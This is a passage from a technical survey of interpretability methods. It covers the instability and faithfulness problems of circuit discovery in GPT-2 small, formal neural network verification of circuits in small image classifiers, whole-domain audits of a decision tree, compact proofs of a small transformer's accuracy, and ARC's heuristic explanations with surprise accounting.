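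In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced this instability by changing how the search scores connections. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the original and weights the gradient at every step equally, while their method gives more weight to steps where the connection's activation changes most. The circuits it found on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

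Wu and colleagues used a better search to find a circuit for each individual prompt, and the circuits still depended on the template in all three tasks they studied, including indirect object identification. In the task of choosing between singular and plural verbs, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no connections. The team argues that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. That claim goes further than the evidence, since circuits with different connections may still carry out the same method, and the BABA circuit did well on sentence structures that the search had not used.

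Good scores on a varied set of prompts can also mislead. Rai and colleagues combined equal numbers of indirect object prompts and prompts in which GPT-2 small has to continue a repeated list of names. A circuit found on the indirect object prompts had a faithfulness score of 0.24 on the lists, and one found on the lists scored −0.47 on the indirect object prompts. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both. Nearly all of its connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so it was probably two mechanisms joined together, which could not be inferred from its faithfulness scores.

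### Changing the patching value

The result can depend on what replaces the removed activations, even if the prompts stay the same. When Shi and colleagues used activations from prompts with other names, removing the indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

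Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They ran four search methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks, including indirect object identification, and compared circuits that the same method found for the same task. Their main faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts.

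They used another 100 prompts to decide which circuit was worse. On most tasks, the worse circuit was the one whose top answer matched the full model's less often, whether or not the model was right. On the later-year task, it was the one that gave fewer valid years. For this comparison, they always took the missing activations from other prompts. The table gives the share of pairs in which faithfulness favoured the worse circuit, for three ways of replacing activations when computing the faithfulness score.

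| Search method | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

In the 13% to 24% of cases in the first column, choosing the worse circuit lowered performance by only about one to two percentage points on average. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement activations for each, one point is about three answers out of 300. The two measures can also disagree harmlessly when two answers are nearly tied, because a tiny shift in probability can change the top answer. The results show that faithfulness is unreliable for choosing between circuits of similar quality, which is a narrower problem than choosing bad circuits over good ones.

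The higher rates in the other two columns are partly due to the design, because Geng and colleagues always used activations from other prompts to determine which circuit was worse. The patching value can still matter a great deal. They also compared altered versions of the later-year circuit, and when they patched with zeros, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, its performance was 25.5 points lower on average.

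Their explanation is that replacing activations makes a circuit operate under unusual conditions, which impair some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets. This is good evidence that the replacements contributed to the errors. It doesn't show that restoring activations makes the score more reliable overall, since they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a restoration might also make a correct ranking wrong.

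Researchers have proved that some circuits in small image classifiers work for a whole range of patching values, but the tests on GPT-2 small compare only a few values.

### Changing how errors are averaged

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts for the model and the circuit separately, then compared the two averages. Errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged, as they can in causal scrubbing. The circuit probably has errors in both directions, since Shi and colleagues found that it did better than the model on 24% of prompts and worse on most of the others.

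Dividing by the model's score creates another problem. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, which is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1. They compared how much the circuit's output and the model's output change when an altered prompt is replaced with the original. Suppose there are only two prompts:

| Prompt | Change in the model | Change in the circuit | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
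| First | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.20 | 10.2 |

The circuit is off by 0.20 on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness is 50 times as high on the first because the model's own change there is so small. The two values average 10.2, which makes the circuit look terrible, but averaging the changes before dividing gives an unfaithfulness of 0, a perfect score.

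Wu and colleagues observed such extremes in GPT-2 small. On one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. They traced the extreme values mostly to division by numbers close to zero and consider this variation largely benign. They are right that a score of 80 need not mean a huge error, but a gap of 0.20 is still an error and could easily change the answer on a prompt where the model was nearly undecided.

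The published indirect object circuit recovered 87% of the average logit difference in the original test and gave the same top answer as the model 99% of the time in tests by Geng and colleagues, but it failed all three strict tests by Shi and colleagues. These results don't contradict one another, because each team measured something different and they did not all use the same patching values.

### A claim about one set of prompts

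A defender of the circuit can reply that Wang and colleagues never claimed it explained all of English. They defined the task by their 15 templates and described their work as a detailed but narrow example, much like the study of a model organism in biology. Three-person sentences are outside the circuit's intended range, so even if it does badly on them, the original explanation may still be right within that range.

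This defence is fair, but it means that the claim applies only to a particular distribution of prompts. Someone would have to test a sixteenth template to learn whether the explanation holds there, and people who use a language model do not keep to a researcher's templates. The defence also lets the researcher choose the range of prompts, and the researcher may group together prompts that the model handles differently. Nor does it resolve the problems with the original kind of prompt, on which the greedy search found large failures of completeness and Shi and colleagues found surplus connections.

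Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, so that the model's behaviour would determine which prompts belong to the task. Rai and colleagues tried something similar, grouping prompts by which connections mattered for each one. This separated the versions of a task in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, but on the other pairs it was not consistently better than random grouping. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. A researcher could analyse the new prompt from scratch, but would then not be relying on the earlier test.

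## Image classifiers checked over whole input regions

The tests on GPT-2 small cover only the prompts that researchers ran, but for some small image classifiers, software can check a circuit on all of the infinitely many images in a region. Hadad and colleagues used such software, called a neural network verifier, to search for circuits and prove that each circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a region.

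### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. It either finds such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that the set contains none. It can also run out of time and give no answer.

The leading verifiers work by calculating bounds. Suppose an input x lies between 0.8 and 1.1 and a neuron computes relu(x − 1). Then x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.1, so the neuron's activation lies between 0 and 0.1. The verifier uses each layer's bounds to calculate the next layer's, until it reaches the output. If the forbidden outputs all lie outside the final bounds, no input in the region can produce them.

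The calculated bounds are usually wider than the network's true range, so they may include forbidden outputs that the network never gives. When they do, the verifier splits the problem, for example into one case where a particular neuron is on and another where it is off, and calculates tighter bounds for each case. Verifiers can often stop long before they have tried every combination of neuron states, but the general problem is still coNP-complete.

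### Joining a network to its circuit

A verifier checks a single network, but testing whether a circuit is faithful requires comparing it with the full network. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network, which feeds both the same input and outputs the scores from both. An output is forbidden if the two scores differ by more than a tolerance δ.

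A network with two neurons shows how this works:

M(x) = relu(x) + 0.5 · relu(x − 1)

C(x) = relu(x)

The circuit C sets the second neuron to zero. At x = 0.9, the circuit and the full network give the same output. If x can be anything from 0.8 to 1.1, the largest gap between their outputs is 0.05, so the circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.1. If the region extends to 1.4, the circuit fails because the gap at x = 1.4 is 0.2. A researcher who tested only x = 0.9 would get the same result in both cases.

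In the combined network, both halves contain the same relu(x), which the verifier can cancel when it subtracts one output from the other. Bounding the two networks separately would not be enough, because on the smaller region M lies between 0.8 and 1.15 and C between 0.8 and 1.1, and those ranges alone would allow a gap of up to 0.35.

### Input robustness

A circuit is input-robust if it stays within the tolerance for every input in the region:

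|C(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

Hadad and colleagues built each region around three test images of the same class. The region contained every image whose pixels were all within a small radius ε of the corresponding pixels in at least one of the three. They set everything outside the circuit to zero and compared the circuit's raw score for the correct class with the network's.

The experiments used four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (synthetic runway images, from which a network predicts a number used to guide a taxiing aircraft). The components were single neurons for MNIST and filters for the other three. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image.

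The team used the one-sweep deletion search described earlier. In one version, they kept a deletion if the circuit stayed within the tolerance on the three images. In the other, they kept it only if the verifier proved that the circuit stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Dataset | Components in the network | Average circuit size, three images tested | Share of those circuits that held over the region | Average circuit size, region verified | Time per verified circuit |
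| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

The verified circuits held in every case because the search accepted a deletion only with a proof. Finding a circuit from the three images took less than a second on average. With the verifier, the search took 18 to 41 seconds for each component it tried to delete. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

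The comparison shows that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement on the images around them. It is less informative about sampling in general, because the sampling search never tried any of the nearby images. A stronger baseline would also test altered copies of the three images, especially copies chosen to make the circuit fail.

The results also depend on the criterion a circuit must meet. In another MNIST experiment, the circuit had to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by at least half of the network's original margin. This time 73% of the circuits from the sampling search held over the region. Circuits from that search averaged about five neurons and the verified ones 12, so verified circuits are not always similar in size to those found by sampling.

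### What the regions leave out

Each region is a small neighbourhood around a chosen image. For MNIST, the radius was 0.01. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and the region around one image covers at most one part in 10¹³³² of all possible 784-pixel images. Almost all possible images are noise, but the region also excludes most recognizable digits, including the same digit in another person's handwriting.

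Larger regions can make the circuit less useful as an explanation. When Hadad and colleagues raised the MNIST radius to 0.05, the verified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the eight filters in the circuit. The whole network always passes the check, so requiring agreement over a wide enough region may produce a circuit nearly as large as the network.

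The tolerance was also fairly loose. It was 2 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and raising one class's raw score by 2 multiplies the odds of that class by about 7.4 if the other scores stay the same. For GTSRB it was 5, and raising the score by that much multiplies the odds by about 148. The main test put no limit on the other classes' scores, so a circuit could pass and still label an image differently from the network.

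### Patching robustness

Setting the missing activations to zero is only one choice, and the GPT-2 results changed when researchers used other values. A circuit is patching-robust if its output stays close to the network's for a whole range of replacement values. The circuit runs on a fixed image x, while the components outside it take the activations they have on another image z:

|C(x, with outside activations from z) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

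To check this, Hadad and colleagues again place the circuit beside the full network, but they run the circuit on x and the full network on z. The full network's activations on z stand in for the components left out of the circuit. The verifier then searches for any z that pushes the circuit's output too far from the full network's output on x. This resembles the search for the worst swap in causal scrubbing, except that the verifier covers a continuous range of swaps.

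The team first found circuits by replacing missing activations with zeros or averages, then checked them over the range.

| Dataset | Held over the range, found with zeros | Held over the range, found with averages | Time per verified circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 5,409 seconds |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 715 seconds |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 2,907 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 176 seconds |

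The circuits the team found with the verifier again held in every case. Timeouts were more common than in the input tests, and the CIFAR-10 percentages exclude 31% of cases.

Patching robustness here is a much milder test than resampling ablation, because z is a slightly altered copy of x, so the components outside the circuit still carry nearly all of their usual information about the image. With a radius of 0.005 on MNIST, the verified circuits averaged 11.3 neurons, compared with 19.9 for those found by patching with zeros. In one run of a later experiment that combined both kinds of robustness, even an empty circuit passed. A pass shows that the output is robust to small errors in the rest of the network, but the rest of the network may still be responsible for most of the output.

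### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Proving that a circuit is faithful does not show that it is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, which their six-component toy network can illustrate. In that network, a circuit is faithful if it always returns x₂. The duplicates v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, and v₆ always outputs 0.

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | How the example could still shrink |
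| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting at least one particular component breaks it | All six components | Delete v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Delete v₂ and v₃ together |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | No deletion works, but {v₁} is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | It can't |

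A search that deletes one component at a time stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Deleting either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, so the search never tests deleting both, which would leave the circuit intact.

This cannot happen if the faithfulness check is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Suppose the search keeps a component because deleting it made the circuit fail. Any subset of the remaining components must also fail, since adding components to a passing subset could not make it fail. One sweep through the network is then enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network's check is not monotonic, because {v₁} passes, {v₁, v₂} fails and {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes again.

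Hadad and colleagues prove that a check requiring input robustness and patching robustness together is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images in the patching region must also be possible on a single image in that region. When a component joins the circuit, it uses its activation on the actual input instead of a replacement value. Under these conditions, the check on the smaller circuit already covered that activation as a possible replacement value, so adding the component creates no new case.

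The condition about mixtures is hard to meet. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, no image can give them different ones. In the experiments, all the replacement values in a run come from a single image, so the combined network does not enforce the condition.

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary. To see how much larger, the team looked for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If the check is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if removing A and B together breaks the network, and so does removing C alone, a faithful circuit needs C and at least one of A and B, so it has at least two components.

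The team tested groups of up to three neurons on the MNIST network, which has 34 neurons and 6,579 such groups. This took thousands of verifier runs for each image. Some of the circuits from the one-sweep search matched the resulting lower bound on size, which proves that they were as small as possible if the check is monotonic.

### A digit classifier checked on every possible input

Some models are structured so that checking the entire domain is practical. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied which parts of an image a digit classifier's output depends on. A claim about which inputs a model needs is simpler than a circuit, which describes the components that process those inputs.

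The classifier is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the image and ends at a leaf with a prediction. Simas divided each image into 16 blocks and reduced the brightness of each block to one of four levels, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. The tree has 121 leaves and labels 76.7% of held-out images correctly. The aim is to preserve the tree's predictions, including the wrong ones.

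On 510 distinct held-out inputs, the smallest selection of blocks that determines every prediction contains 11 of the 16, and five different selections of that size work. Simas found this minimum by trying all 65,536 possible selections. For each pair of inputs with different predictions, a sufficient selection must include at least one block on which the two inputs differ.

The tree needs 15 blocks over all 4.3 billion inputs. Simas took one of the 11-block selections and found four omitted blocks that can each change the prediction while the rest of the input stays the same. Both audits use the same classifier, so the four extra blocks are due entirely to the larger domain.

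The tree's leaves make it possible to check every input without listing them. Each leaf covers a set of allowed levels for each block, and every input belongs to exactly one leaf. Consider a tree with two blocks and three leaves:

| Leaf | Levels of block 1 | Levels of block 2 | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 or 1 | any | 3 |
| B | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 8 |
| C | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 8 |

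Block 1 cannot be left out if two leaves with different predictions share a level of block 2. Leaves A and B share level 0, so the inputs (0, 0) and (2, 0) look the same without block 1, but the tree predicts 3 for one and 8 for the other. Block 2 can be left out, even though the tree reads it, because leaf A shares no level of block 1 with B or C.

With 121 leaves, there are at most 7,260 pairs of leaves to compare, and that number depends only on the tree. A computer could also list all 4.3 billion inputs, but not if there were 64 blocks.

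Checking every combination also removes the ambiguity about which blocks matter, because there can be only one smallest sufficient selection. If two selections of blocks are each sufficient, the blocks they share are sufficient by themselves. Given two inputs that agree on the shared blocks, a third can copy the first selection's blocks from the first input and all other blocks from the second. The third input then agrees with the first input on the first selection and with the second input on the second selection, so all three get the same prediction. The argument fails on the 510 held-out inputs because the third input may not be among them.

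Many of the 4.3 billion inputs don't look like handwriting, so someone who is sure the classifier will only receive real digits could reasonably object that 15 blocks is too strict. Simas accepts that a domain of plausible inputs would need its own audit. But the 11-block result covers only 510 particular inputs, so it doesn't settle what happens on other plausible digits either.

The method requires a small tree. Simas proves that checking whether even one input can be left out is coNP-complete when a compact logic circuit describes the model. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions with a simple rule in each, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

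### How far verifiers reach

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues used, won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

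The organizers' collection includes one set of problems that closely resembles the hardness proof described earlier. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random logical formula with up to 100 variables, and the verifier has to determine whether any assignment makes the formula true. The inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so each network has a second output that rules out values other than 0 and 1. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 problems. A kind of problem that is hard in the worst case can therefore be manageable at this size, though random formulas may be easier than ones an attacker has chosen.

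Verifiers can succeed on networks with many parameters. The biggest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. The winner proved all 18 properties for it. Some of these properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves far less to check than a region where every pixel can change.

Transformers are harder to check. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-2 small. Their designers had also replaced layer normalization, a standard transformer operation that is difficult to bound, with a simpler operation. Each pixel could change by one step out of 255. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. The verifier's own team had designed this problem set and left out problems that a simpler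 method could already settle, so α,β-CROWN would settle a larger share of ordinary images.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose false proofs, because its designers had mostly removed the problems with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers also model networks with exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations, which can change the answer in borderline cases. The organizers want verifiers to eventually supply proofs that other software can check.

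### What blocks their use on large language models

Attention is one obstacle because an attention head multiplies activations that can all vary at once and passes some of them through an exponential function. This can't be reduced to a short list of linear cases, whereas a ReLU neuron needs only two, one on each side of its threshold. The bounds also grow looser with each layer, and a large model has dozens of layers.

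Input regions are harder to choose for text than for images, because a pixel can become slightly lighter or darker but a word can't be changed slightly. One set of problems in the competition converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers. For each sentence, the designers drew a box around the numbers for its rephrasings, and the verifier checked whether a small classifier gave the right label throughout the box. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, finding 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the box can contain points that match no sentence, and the check covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

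A verifier could instead cover all sequences of tokens up to a given length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a method that only observes a model's answers may have to try every sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. It recommends domains that follow a precise pattern, such as a formal grammar, so that a verifier can handle many sequences together. This works for well-defined tasks but not for arbitrary user input.

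Searching for a circuit takes much longer than checking one because it requires many tests. At 20 seconds per test, roughly the rate for the traffic-sign network, testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections once would take about seven and a half days. Each test would also be far harder than on the traffic-sign network, and current verifiers might not finish it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise attributes the use of small models in this line of work to the difficulty of scaling verification to modern transformers.

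Researchers can also design a model to be easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes this approach and limits its claims to whether a circuit matches a simple program on a declared set of inputs. A solver then either confirms the match or returns a counterexample. For existing models, researchers can instead use an understanding of the mechanism to shorten the proof.

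## A small transformer with proved accuracy bounds

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer solves a problem, then used that explanation to shorten a proof about its accuracy. The explanation shows which inputs can be treated alike, so the proof covers millions of inputs but requires checking far fewer. A general-purpose verifier, by contrast, calculates its bounds from a network's weights without using an explanation of how the network works.

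### The model and the claim

The transformer reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, or about 2.3% of the number of possible inputs. On average, the copies get 99.92% of all possible inputs right.

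For each copy, the team wanted to prove a statement of this form, with b as high as possible:

share of all inputs that the network gets right ≥ b

This is a whole-domain check, but it allows exceptions. A bound of 95% still permits errors on up to 5% of the inputs.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the result of running that calculation on a particular network. The team uses the explanation only to choose a good calculation, so a wrong explanation can make the bound too low but never false. Causal scrubbing lacks this guarantee, since a false hypothesis can score 100%. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and the team leaves the effect of rounding to future work.

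### Running every input

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the right answers. For K = 4 this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. Adding one more number to the sequence gives 64 times as many inputs and makes each run a little longer.

| K | Possible inputs | Operations, brute force | Operations, shorter proof | Accuracy proved by the shorter proof |
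| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 88.4% |

For K = 20, brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the shorter proof takes less than two minutes.

### How the network finds the largest number

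The attention head divides its attention among the numbers in the sequence, in shares that add up to 1. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their shares, so the largest number usually gets the highest score.

In the sequence (50, 20, 49, 7), for example, 50 gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets 23%, and the other two get almost none. In (50, 49, 49, 49), 50 gets only about 53%. Near-ties like this are the hardest cases for the network and for the proofs.

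Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences contain nothing larger. The output also depends slightly on each number's position in the sequence and on a direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the head.

### A proof that skips most inputs

The network answers correctly if every wrong answer scores lower than the right one. For each wrong answer, the gap between the two scores is a sum of three terms:

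score of wrong answer − score of right answer = direct term + position term + token term

The proof shows that this sum is negative for as many sequences as possible.

1. The direct term depends only on the last number, the largest number and the wrong answer in question, so the team calculates it exactly.
2. The position term is an average over positions, weighted by attention. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so the proof uses that value.
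3. The token term is also a weighted average, but assuming the worst in the same way would mean assuming that the head ignores the largest number. The bound would then be 0%. The team instead proved that a mixed sequence is never worse than the worst of several simpler ones, in which all the numbers that are neither the largest nor the last are equal.
4. For each simpler sequence, the proof checks the arrangements of its numbers that could be worst for the network.

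In the sequence (20, 35, 50, 12), changing the 35 to 20 and changing the 20 to 35 push the token term in opposite directions, or leave it unchanged. At least one of these changes therefore makes the sequence at least as hard for the network. If the network passes the check for both (20, 20, 50, 12) and (35, 35, 50, 12), it must also be right on (20, 35, 50, 12), so there is no need to run that sequence.

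This lets the proof count sequences in large groups. For example, one group contains all sequences that end in 12 and have one 50 and two smaller numbers in the first three places. The 50 can go in any of three places and each smaller number has 50 possible values, so the group has 3 × 50², or 7,500, sequences. The proof checks only 50 cases, one for each value the two smaller numbers can share. If all of them pass except the case with two 49s, the proof certifies 3 × 49², or 7,203, sequences. It counts the other 297 as errors, although the network may get many of them right.

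The proof needs about 179,000 cases in total for K = 4. When many cases share a value, the proof calculates it only once, which saves further work. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

On average, the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences undecided, while the network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Because the proof certifies specific groups of sequences, the team can reweight those groups to calculate a bound for a different distribution of inputs. The new bound is of little use if that distribution consists mostly of undecided sequences, as it might if an attacker chose the inputs.

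### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The other 100 strategies need even less computation, at least for large vocabularies. They do not consider every combination of largest number, last number and repeated number. Since small numbers get little attention, the proof can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one case. If the largest number is 50 and the chosen gap is 3, the proof assumes the worst behaviour of any number up to 47. It counts every sequence that contains a 48 or 49 alongside the 50 as an error. This reduces the 179,000 cases to about 6,300.

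Grouping creates a new problem, because one proof may combine two worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose one term is 0 or 10 depending on some number y, and another is always its negative, so their true total is always 0. Minimizing them separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10. The team's averaging trick moves the predictable part of one term into the other before minimizing, which lets the two cancel.

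The proof can also simplify the head's attention scores, which form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so a single list with one score per column describes almost the whole table. The proof can use that list and bound whatever it leaves out.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks for K = 4.

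| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Small numbers grouped, no averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Grouped, with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Grouped, with simplified attention and a cheaper bound on its errors | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |
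| Grouped, with a simplified direct path and a crude bound on its errors | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

The last bound certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. In a network this small, most of the reduction in computation comes from the cubic proof, which needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Grouping small numbers cuts the operations by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by 25 percentage points. Simplifying attention slightly increases the number of operations, since it needs fewer only in larger networks.

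### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues argue that a proof's length and the strength of its bound together show how well someone understands a network. Both are needed because brute force gives a perfect bound without any explanation, and anyone can prove in one line that accuracy is at least 0%.

The team measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free numbers in the parts it treats as black boxes. Brute force treats the whole network as a black box, so it leaves about a billion numbers unexplained, 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. Strategies that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to have shorter proofs.

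That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure counts what a proof has to check by enumeration, and enumeration also makes a proof long. The parts of the proof that the team failed to shorten are better evidence. They found no efficient way to bound the head's copying behaviour without multiplying out the matrices, and they also had no detailed account of how the weights produce that behaviour.

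The team tested the role of faithfulness by comparing networks under the same strategy. Networks that fit the simplified account of attention better tended to have stronger bounds, even though the proofs were equally long. In the clearest case, differences in fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. For the larger values of K and a larger vocabulary, the figure ranged from 22% to 42%.

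Across strategies, the pattern is reversed, and proofs that use more understanding have weaker bounds. These proofs compress the network more, and each compression based on an imperfect explanation weakens the bound. Comparisons within a single strategy are therefore more relevant for judging faithfulness.

A weak bound does not show which part of an explanation is wrong, or even that any part is wrong. The explanation may describe everything important about the network and still leave small errors that the proof cannot bound tightly.

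### Structureless noise

Suppose a calculation adds 100 small errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in either direction. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total as large as 10 in either direction. Multiplication makes the problem worse, because each error can magnify the next.

The attention scores in the small transformer come from multiplying four matrices. After the team removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. In the network they examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise matters little. The team tried several ways to prove that the noise has little effect.

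| Method | Proved limit on the noise | Equivalent difference between two numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Bound the differences within each row, after removing more patterns | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the matrices, then bound the largest possible stretch | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Bound the largest stretch of each matrix separately | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the overall size of each matrix separately | 2,732 | 390 |

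With a limit of 43, the proof cannot rule out that a number six below the maximum gets as much attention as the maximum. With a limit of 2,732, it cannot rule out anything, since the numbers only go up to 63. Every row uses the same network, and only the method of bounding the noise differs.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up, so a proof has to carry out the full calculation or assume the worst case. This transformer has only one layer, and errors can compound many more times in a deep network, so noise is a serious obstacle to extending the method.

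The team planned to move on to a one-layer transformer with a block of ReLU neurons, trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it. But researchers first need a faithful enough explanation, and Gross and colleagues leave open whether they can find one for large models.

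### Explanations that can be overturned

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, was more pessimistic about proofs. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, mainly because it is hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, although there is no known reason for any digit to appear more often than the others.

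ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes that parts of a calculation are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and gives a best guess on that basis. For π, the guess is that one digit in ten is a zero. The guess has to change if someone later finds a pattern in the digits, whereas a proof would have to hold for every pattern that might exist.

Researchers already reason this way about circuits. Suppose one neuron in an image classifier detects curves and strongly activates a later curve detector. Another neuron might cancel the first neuron's effect, but researchers usually assume none does unless they have found one.

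ARC applied the idea to the same transformer that Gross and colleagues studied. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, but they are not guarantees.

### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, ARC needs another way to judge explanations. Its proposal, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

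total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

Both parts are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side. The first part is similar to the length of a proof, and the second is similar to the looseness of the proof's bound.

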